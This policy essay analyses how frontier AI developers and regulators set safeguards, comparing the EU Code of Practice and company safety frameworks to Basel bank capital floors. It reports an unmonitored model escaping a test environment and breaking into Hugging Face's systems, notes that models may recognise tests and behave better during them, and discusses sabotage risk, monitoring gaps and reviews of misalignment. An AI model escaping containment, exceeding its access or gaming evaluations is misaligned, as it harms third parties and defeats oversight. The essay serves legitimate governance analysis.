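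Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide" safety margin in these comparisons, to allow for measurement error. This is in tension with the allowance for minor increases. If the reference scores 50 and the benchmark is accurate to within three points, a cautious developer would want the new model to score 47 or less, while a less cautious one might accept 51 as a minor increase, and either could cite the text in support.

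The AI Office does not have to approve the claim before release. The developer must justify it in the model report, which is due when the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after the original deadline. In the interim report, the developer must explain its decision to release the model, including any role outside evaluators played, but not why the model counts as similarly safe. Regulators might therefore not see the argument for skipping outside evaluation until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

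If a reference model later loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model that has just lost its main evidence of safety, and the developer could easily have released a successor by then. The developer must still update its report within a reasonable time if the case for acceptable risk has been seriously undermined.

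The public cannot easily tell how often developers use this relief, because the duties it removes include publishing a summary. Signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement the chapter's measures on 17 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office could publish the number of claims it receives without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

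A developer can also go without outside evaluation if it fails to find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This is a sensible principle, similar to Mehta's rule for labs that disclose too little. But the Code lets the developer choose the size of the adjustment, which could be close to zero.

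### Security

Of the Code's rules, those on security come closest to a fixed default. Each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups that are not working for a state. The Code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A developer can plan for stronger attackers, but it can't set a lower goal by judging that only amateurs would try to steal its model.

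The Code lists 25 security objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters (weights) while they are stored or being moved, and the measure is strong encryption with securely stored keys. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution to the AI Office.

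The objectives cannot be waived, but developers can choose how to meet them. This flexibility suits a field where better methods appear quickly, and it avoids forcing a company to install something that does not fit its systems. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a substitute is as good, and two security engineers could easily disagree. Several measures also apply only "as appropriate", and the objective on independent outside validation applies only if the developer decides that its internal expertise is inadequate.

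A model is exempt from all of these security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when they could download a better one.

However, the Code does not specify how to decide whether a model is inferior to a downloadable one if it is, for example, worse at coding but better at virology. The safest reading is that the model must be weaker at everything relevant to the four risks, because using an overall average would let a developer leave a specialised and dangerous model unprotected.

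The exemption also covers more than its reasoning justifies. The 25 objectives include protection against tampering with training data, sabotage by insiders, and models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems. A free and stronger alternative makes theft less attractive, but it doesn't protect the customers of a model that someone has secretly altered. A better exemption would lift only the measures against theft and keep those against sabotage.

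Unusually, no regulator controls the threshold. Whenever a company releases a stronger downloadable model, more models become exempt. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe or come from a company that signed the Code. To stop the default obligations from covering fewer models in this way, a regulator would have to rewrite the exemption.

### A safety margin without a number

When developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must add a safety margin. It has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users will get round the safeguards. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk.

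Suppose a developer's framework requires strict safeguards once a model scores 60 on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 50. If the developer adds a margin of five points, it treats the score as 55 and the strict safeguards don't apply, but if it adds 15, it treats the score as 65 and they do. The developer chooses the margin and gains from a small one. Basel's market-risk rules avoid this problem by setting a minimum multiplier and tying it to the bank's track record.

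AI developers have a much more limited track record, but Samwald and colleagues say the margin should take into account the accuracy of similar past assessments. If later and better testing showed that a developer's first scores for its last three models were 4, 7 and 10 points too low, a five-point margin would have been too small for two of them. The developer has to describe its margins in the model report, so the AI Office could ask for this record and reject any margin smaller than the developer's past errors.

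## How AI developers set their own safeguards, and how reliable their assessments are

The risk tiers and safeguards that developers use under the Code of Practice usually come from their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A favourable test result can save a developer a lot of work, much as a low estimate of the risk that borrowers will default lets a bank hold less capital.

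### Which safeguards follow from which finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The main safeguards are:

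| Finding | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below High | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| High | Security controls; protection against misuse before release | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Security controls |
| Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | The same |

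OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If automated test results fall below preset levels, the group can conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. The relief is then total, as it is for exempt systems under Article 6. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The framework's detailed safeguards are only illustrations, so, as under the Code, there are no fixed requirements to which a percentage floor could apply.

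Outsiders can't easily tell who does the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that had passed a danger threshold normally needed a package of safeguards called ASL-3 before release. The package includes stronger protection against theft, as well as classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers.

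The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has two lists for each threshold. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

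Anthropic will not commit to the second list by itself. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This may well be true, but it means that competition, not a finding that its models are safe, leads Anthropic to promise less than it believes safety requires. A legal minimum that also bound its competitors would remove part of its reason for promising less.

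The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched dangerous abilities with recommended security levels. These ranged from the second RAND level, for models that could greatly help someone cause mass casualties with weapons, to the fourth, for models that could fully automate AI research. Before releasing a model that had passed a misuse threshold, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve it. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

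### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, conclude that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay "more protective" than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

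The last condition sets a floor, but that floor depends on how strong the competitor's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards normally stop 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stop 30% (invented figures), the minimum drops to just above 30%, whereas a floor at 72.5% of the normal level would be about 69%. If the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguards satisfy the condition. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass, because weakening a model's safeguards adds less danger when an equally capable model without safeguards is already available.

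As a single decision, this can be sensible, because blocking a request does little good if the same person can easily get the answer elsewhere. But the clause has the same weakness as the Code's security exemption for models that are inferior to a downloadable one, because the least careful developer determines what the others must do. If every developer had such a clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst developer's.

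Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's only when it uses the clause.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a looser provision in a footnote. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the old and new texts, quotes the start of it. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might have lowered its own requirements. It would have acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to regulate, but the footnote set no minimum for the lowered requirements.

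Under the 2026 policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 or stronger protections for models past the first chemical and biological threshold, whatever other developers do. It also commits to following the stricter industry-wide list if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. ASL-3 therefore remains the minimum for these models even if a careless competitor keeps Anthropic from moving up to that list.

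This makes ASL-3 a core requirement that cannot be waived, and the closest thing to a floor in these frameworks. But it lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps it in the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though most of the changes after the first were small.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set no minimum level of safeguards. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

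### California's law

US law gives these frameworks some force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and which safeguards they will apply depending on the result. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

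A developer's own finding lowers its duties indirectly. If the developer places a model below its own threshold, the model needs only the safeguards that the developer's framework assigns to that level. The law sets no minimum for these safeguards. The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the floor formula, f is zero, and the developer chooses both D and S.

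A company may also comply with the law through a different framework from the one it is best known for. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document to show how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles California's definitions in separate compliance documents. Where a voluntary framework is stricter, its extra requirements may therefore have no legal force.

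### Assessments that came out too low

The clearest example of a developer misjudging its own model comes from OpenAI. In 2026, one of its unreleased models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

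OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how this was possible. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. A low estimate of risk therefore removed a safeguard and saved money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing it covers, so monitoring $10 million of model use would cost about $2 million. Outsiders cannot tell whether the saving influenced the estimate of risk, because an honest mistake would have looked the same.

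OpenAI responded by no longer relying on that judgement. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in a safety test or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. Staff can no longer leave out a run because it seems harmless, so OpenAI's own rules now effectively have a non-waivable core.

Anthropic has had trouble with monitoring too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, discusses an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

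Tests of dangerous abilities also tend to underestimate what models can do. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later discover better prompts and tools. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, developers commonly aim to test models without underestimating them. But Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (2026) still includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

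Leaving out such a technique can lead developers to greatly underestimate a model's capabilities. For example, a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and it now tracks these gaps. Developers can make this kind of error without a financial motive, but it still leads to fewer safeguards.

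A developer can also reduce its obligations by changing its rules as a model approaches a threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against skilled insiders is very hard. But a company with no model near the threshold would have had less reason to hurry.

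The second case is more ambiguous. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold. Its threshold for AI research is met only if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automation.

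This looks like changing the rules to avoid triggering them, but the new policy is also stricter in one way. It has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, which requires only moderate autonomy. Anthropic has to describe that risk in regular public reports, even if its models are far from being able to replace its researchers.

### Safeguards adopted before anyone had shown a danger

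In several other cases, developers took extra precautions when they were uncertain about risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic also responded to its doubts about subjective assessments by writing sabotage risk reports for all new models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even though its policy did not yet require them.

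OpenAI took more disruptive precautions with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It also applied its strictest security requirements, which paused a significant share of the work on Astra. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

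OpenAI acted on a suspicion that turned out to be right, but it had to write the safeguards after the need for them arose. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. It decided what a Critical model required while every extra requirement was delaying its own research. By contrast, a bank's regulator sets the standard risk weights before the bank makes a loan.

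A randomised trial provides some evidence that the biology precautions of 2025 came early. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

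The result does not show that the companies overestimated the risk. Each had said only that its model might give novices meaningful help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from about 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that they succeeded about 1.4 times as often overall, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those available now.

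The trial suggests that assessments can understate or overstate risk, though nobody knows which error is larger. A laboratory test may miss some of a model's ability, while inferring real-world harm from that ability may overstate the danger, because causing harm takes more than knowing how.

The precautions are evidence that developers don't always choose the least burdensome answer, but they don't rule out bias. Treating a model as dangerous can be easier than proving that it isn't, especially when the safeguards are ready and don't prevent the release. Plosser and Santos found that understatement was worst at banks with little capital, which benefited most from low estimates. The equivalent test in AI would be a finding that forces a company to stop development or buy security against the best-equipped attackers. Astra is the closest case to this. OpenAI accepted a burdensome finding there,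 but it had just suffered an embarrassing incident.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has let outsiders check its reasoning more than once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts for its review.

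A review is useful if it gets a company to correct its argument, even when the conclusion stays the same. Reviews in 2026 led to changes before the final text. METR (2026) reviewed versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to be changed to resemble the March version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the March version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR also wrote an original and an updated review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

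In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". In an October review of that section, METR tended to agree with "low", but gave limited model capabilities as the main reason, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

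That last doubt makes METR's agreement much less reassuring. Suppose a reviewer would agree with a low-risk finding nine times out of ten when the risk is low, and six times out of ten when it is high. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5. The argument from limited capabilities will also stop holding as models become more capable, and it depends on tests that tend to miss what a model can do.

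METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but a reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Companies have some control over this kind of review because they invite the reviewers and decide how much to show them. Anthropic has given up a little of this control. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and to request reviews.

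A rival may be more willing than the developer itself to find fault with a model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than it expected. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of whether models make up facts, though they also gave fewer wrong answers than OpenAI's models.

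These results show that a second tester can find weaknesses, but they don't measure bias in either company's risk assessments, because neither company compared its findings with the other's risk estimate for the same model. Switching off safeguards also makes a model look more dangerous than the product people use, and a competitor has an incentive to report problems.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest equivalent to the Basel Committee's same-portfolio exercise. In this pilot, METR assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whereas many assessors rated the same borrowers in the Basel exercise, METR alone assessed four companies with different models and controls. Having a single assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but measuring how accurately each company judges itself would also require the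 company's own estimate of the same risk, made before it saw METR's.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks were largely confined to narrow technical questions. They found little evidence that anyone outside the companies checked whether the companies followed their own frameworks. These checks also mostly excluded internal use of unreleased models, although METR's pilot has since begun to cover it.

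### Why the evidence is weaker than for banks

Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same company when only one bank saved capital by giving a low figure. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI developers. A developer usually assesses only its own models and nearly always has something to gain from a favourable result. There are also few developers to study, and METR's pilot covered only four.

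Researchers also lack outcomes to check the estimates against. Estimates of loan defaults can be checked against the thousands of companies that default each year, but the frameworks concern disasters that should almost never happen. If a developer's true chance of causing one were 5% a year, it would still have a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about whether an estimate of 1% was too low. Smaller incidents are more common, but outsiders learn about them mainly when a company or a victim discloses them.

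Developers often give no numerical risk estimate that could be checked against events. Touzet and colleagues point out that published risk estimates mostly measure what models can do, and that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. An attack wouldn't show whether a score of 50 on a biology test was right or wrong. A rating of "very low" is almost as hard to check, unless the company says how often it expects events with that rating to occur.

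AI models also change too fast for a long track record to build up. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, and companies change their thresholds and tests between releases. Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them, a problem banks do not have with mortgages. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working towards full safety cases, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

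A weaker version of the German test might be possible. A company that already applies its biology safeguards to all its leading models gains little by understating their biological abilities, but it may still gain by understating abilities that would trigger new safeguards. If outside testers found that its estimates were too low mainly for the latter, that would suggest bias. The test would need many more outside results than anyone has published, and it would have to account for some abilities being harder to measure than others.

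For now, the evidence supports the first premise only in part. Developers gain from low estimates and have sometimes underestimated their models, but nobody has shown that this incentive caused the errors, and the precautionary decisions are evidence against a large, consistent bias. The second premise has better support. Outside review has improved some reports, but it covers a small part of what developers decide for themselves, and METR doubts that its own methods would reveal a higher risk. The ECB's inspectors could compare a bank's estimates with years of defaults and order it to hold more capital, whereas METR has no comparable record and no power to give orders.

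## Turning AI safeguards into something a floor can measure

A floor is a share of the default obligations, so a regulator has to be able to measure those obligations, and they have to be sound enough to serve as a baseline. Bank capital is a single amount of money that can absorb any kind of loss, whereas AI safeguards differ in kind, and doing more of one often does nothing about the danger that another would have prevented.

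### Why points do not work

A regulator could try to create a common unit by giving each safeguard a number of points, as in this invented package:

| Safeguard | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Security of the model's weights | 25 |
| Outside testing | 20 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 20 |
| Monitoring | 15 |
| Incident reporting | 10 |
| Staged release (a small group of users first, then more) | 10 |
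| **Total** | **100** |

Under a 72.5% floor, a developer can decide that nobody would bother to steal its model, drop all of its security, and still pass with 75%.

The regulator could not fix this by changing the points. A developer can entirely drop any one safeguard worth 27.5 points or less, and at least three of the six will always be in that range, because four safeguards worth more than 27.5 points each would total over 100.

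The total is also a poor measure of the remaining danger. Suppose attackers can reach a model's dangerous abilities either by stealing the weights or by getting round the product's safeguards. With the full package, the yearly chances of success are 2% and 3% respectively, or about 5% combined. Without security, the chance of theft rises to 20% and the combined chance to about 22%. A thief can also strip out the safeguards against misuse, so the 20 points awarded for them reflect no protection once the weights are stolen. A developer that instead dropped monitoring and incident reporting would also have 75 points, but its main problem would be that misuse went unnoticed for longer.

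Measuring each safeguard by how much risk it removes would be the natural fix, but it requires reliable ways to get from laboratory tests to real-world risk. Touzet and colleagues, who argue that decision-makers need estimates of harm and likelihood, list such methods as future work. Points based on today's risk estimates would also depend on the kind of uncertain modelling that makes a floor attractive. Basel avoids this circularity by keeping banks' main models out of the standardised figure.

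Bank regulators also use more than one measure. In the crisis that began in 2007, many banks with adequate capital got into trouble because they had not managed their supply of cash prudently. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* therefore requires banks to hold a separate stock of cash and easily sold assets, large enough to cover their net outflows during 30 days of severe stress. A bank with twice the capital it needs must still hold the full stock. The Committee thought this requirement could not measure every aspect of liquidity risk, so it also gave supervisors monitoring tools.

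### Three forms of floor for one package

Without a common unit, a regulator can still set a floor for each safeguard, in whatever form suits that safeguard. Here is the same package with invented defaults. The 72.5% comes from Basel and serves only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Safeguard | Default | Developer's own assessment | Form of floor | What it owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | 40 days | 10 days | Ratio of 72.5% | 29 days |
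| Staged release | 60 days of limited access | 20 days | Ratio of 72.5% | 43.5 days |
| Weight security | Level 4 of 5 | Level 1 | Tier limit of one level | Level 3 |
| Misuse safeguards | Level 3 of 3 | Level 1 | Tier limit of one level | Level 2 |
| Monitoring | All use of the model | None | Non-waivable core | All use |
| Incident reporting | All serious incidents | None | Non-waivable core | All serious incidents |

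A ratio suits outside testing and staged release because both take time, which is easy to count. But the rule would have to define what counts as a day of testing, because five specialists with full access to a model can learn far more in a day than one person typing questions into the public product.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, already has some useful wording for this. Under the chapter, testers should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a doctorate or three years of relevant work. They should also have enough computing power and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A default of 40 days would therefore allow about 20 days for each of two risks,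 such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Even well-defined days are not equally useful. If testers need six days per risk to get access and adapt their tests, the default leaves 28 days of actual testing and the floor leaves 17, which is 61% of the default rather than 72.5%. The developer's proposed 10 days would not cover the preparation. Staged release has a similar problem, since a developer could limit access to ten friendly customers who never try anything dangerous for all 43.5 days.

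Ratios make no sense for security levels, because the levels are only labels for increasingly capable attackers. Multiplying level 4 by 72.5% gives 2.9, but the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller or larger than the step from 3 to 4. A tier limit instead restricts how many levels a developer can drop. If the default is level 4 and the limit is one level, a developer that thinks level 1 is enough must still provide level 3, which on RAND's scale roughly means keeping out organised criminals but not the hackers of a leading state. The regulator has to set the default level. Because the Code lets developers phase in security as a model becomes more capable, the regulator would also need to say which abilities call for which level.

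Levels for misuse safeguards should describe how well the safeguards resist attack, not which ones are installed. Two developers can both install a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, yet one classifier may resist skilled attackers for months while the other fails in an afternoon. Level 1 might mean resisting casual attempts, level 2 a skilled person working for a week, and level 3 a skilled team working for several months. Outside testers could check this, although their results would only cover the attacks they tried. Touzet and colleagues note that today's models are too opaque for the firm guarantees that other safety-critical industries use.

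Monitoring and incident reporting belong in the core because they can reveal a mistaken assessment. If a developer wrongly decides that its model can't break into computer systems and therefore stops watching for break-ins, it gives up its best chance of discovering the mistake. Something close to this happened at OpenAI before its model broke into Hugging Face. To decide what goes in the core, a regulator could ask whether anyone would still discover an error in the assessment if the developer dropped a given duty. By that standard, the core should also include record-keeping and some outside testing, though the ratio already preserves the testing.

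But these duties mostly reveal harm after it has begun. Under the Code, once a developer learns that its model was involved, it normally has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These reports can help prevent a second accident but not the first. If a single accident could be catastrophic, the core also needs a requirement that prevents harm, such as a minimum level of security.

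### What each form costs a low-risk model

Now suppose the developer in the table was right, and its model really needed only 10 days of testing and the lowest level of security. The floor would then make it pay for things it did not need. The 20% for monitoring is OpenAI's estimate of its own costs, and the other figures are invented:

| Form | Unnecessary work | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
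| Ratio | 19 days of outside testing at €20,000 a day | €380,000 |
| Ratio | 23.5 days of limited access at €50,000 a day in lost sales | About €1.2 million |
| Tier limit | Security two levels higher than needed | €10 million a year |
| Tier limit | Misuse safeguards one level higher than needed | €500,000 a year |
| Core | Monitoring, at 20% of €10 million of computing | €2 million a year |
| Core | Incident reporting with almost nothing to report | €50,000 a year |

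Security is the biggest cost here, but the amount depends heavily on the company. A large developer that already protects a dangerous model at level 4 would pay little to keep a harmless one in the same place, while a start-up with a single harmless model would pay the whole €10 million. A tier limit on security could therefore favour the largest companies.

Monitoring costs grow with use, so they are highest for models with many users, even harmless ones. The cost of outside testing doesn't depend on how many users a model has, but the 19 extra working days it takes could delay the release by almost four weeks. Incident reporting is the easiest duty to justify, because a model that causes no incidents requires hardly any paperwork.

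Users bear some of the burden of stricter misuse safeguards, which tend to block more harmless requests. A biology student might get fewer answers from a model that could never have helped anyone build a weapon.

Banks complained about the same kind of unfairness. Four financial industry associations argued in a joint letter that a floor would probably restrict banks with better-than-average loans or risk management the most (IIF, GFMA, ISDA and CREFC, 2015). They were right about banks whose low figures are accurate. But a bank with a careless model produces low figures too, and the floor exists because supervisors can't reliably tell the two kinds of bank apart.

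### One floor per risk, or one for everything

In the testing example, the default of 40 days consists of 20 for biological weapons and 20 for cyberattacks. A regulator could require 29 days in total, or 14.5 for each risk.

A developer whose new model is very good at writing software might expect it to be dangerous in cyberattacks but useless in biology, and so plan 30 days of cyber testing and no biology testing. The plan would meet a single floor on total testing. With a floor for each risk, the developer would have to add 14.5 days of biology testing, bringing the total to 44.5 days, which is more than the full default.

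If the developer is right about biology, the floor on the total gives the better result, because testers can concentrate on the real danger. If the developer is wrong, it could release a model whose knowledge of pathogens no outsider has examined. Missing a dangerous ability in biology could do far more harm than wasting 14.5 days, so separate floors look better for risks of that size.

A regulator could reduce the drawback by combining a floor on the total with a small minimum for each risk. If preparation takes six days, a minimum of eight days per risk would leave two for a quick check. The developer would owe 38 days in total, and a surprising result in biology could trigger the full 20 days for that risk.

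The average effect of the two designs is a poor guide to which is better. In a 2014 consultation, the Basel Committee asked banks to compare different floors on the assumption that each would produce the same total capital. *Appendix I*, an unsigned response, called this unsound because the floors would affect banks very differently depending on their mix of business. Similarly, in the AI example, a developer that planned five days for each risk would owe 29 days under either design, so the choice matters only for developers with uneven plans.

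The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/22* (2022), a consultation paper on the UK rules, argues that a single floor on the total recognises diversification between risks and avoids penalising specialised businesses too heavily. Both reasons are worth testing against AI.

The diversification argument mostly fails for AI, because days spent on cyber testing don't help when a model gives someone instructions for a pathogen. Separate dangers also add up, so two independent 1% chances of disaster make a 1.99% chance of at least one.

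The argument about specialists applies better to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority expected the floor to affect mutuals (customer-owned lenders) more because they concentrate on home loans and the law limits how far they can diversify. It proposed including them anyway, partly because a lender that depends on fewer models for one kind of loan may suffer more if a model is wrong. By the same reasoning, a company that builds only coding models should face a full floor on cyber testing, though this is a much weaker reason to make it spend weeks on biology testing.

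Separate floors also need clear borders between risks. The BBA warned that such borders might not be straightforward to draw, even for banks. A test of whether an AI model can escape a closed environment and hack other computers is relevant to both cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer might count the same days of testing toward both floors. The regulator would have to assign each test to one risk or accept some double counting.

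The Code requires a developer to find both each risk and the overall risk acceptable, which suggests combining floors for individual risks with floors for the whole model. A regulator could set floors for testing and misuse safeguards risk by risk, since the right tests and filters differ between risks. Weight security, monitoring and incident reporting apply to every risk, so they need only one floor per model. The security level should match the model's most dangerous ability, because anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

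### A floor inherits the errors of its default

Measuring the default obligations is no use if they are the wrong ones. If they include no test for some danger, a floor set at 72.5% of them will not require one either.

A default that is too strict causes a different problem. Without a floor, self-assessment partly corrects the error, because a developer with a harmless model can use it to go from 40 days down to the 10 it needs. A floor stops that reduction at 29 days. Errors in the default therefore do more harm when there is a floor, so the regulator should be more confident in a default that has one than in a default from which developers can freely depart.

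Bank regulators faced this problem before they introduced the output floor. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) says the standardised approach to credit risk must be an "effective backstop" to banks' models. But the Basel Committee had found in its own review that the old version of the approach sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated risk.

For example, a bank may lend to a company that exists only to own one power station or ship and repays the loan from the asset's earnings. The old table treated this like any other company loan, and the European Commission concluded that the table could not be a credible benchmark for models of such lending. The old treatment of shareholdings was also too crude, because it did not reflect that shareholders lose more than senior lenders when a company fails. A floor based on that table would have been too low for some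 of a bank's riskiest assets.

The Basel Committee revised the table, but some oddities remained. A financially strong, publicly traded company with no credit rating gets a risk weight of 100% in countries that let banks use outside ratings, but can get 65% in countries that do not. Suppose a bank makes only loans like this and its model gives very low weights. For the same borrower and model, the 72.5% floor would require €58,000 of capital per €1 million lent in the first group of countries and €37,700 in the second, at the 8% minimum. The BBA had warned in 2015 that national differences in the standardised rules would carry over into the floor.

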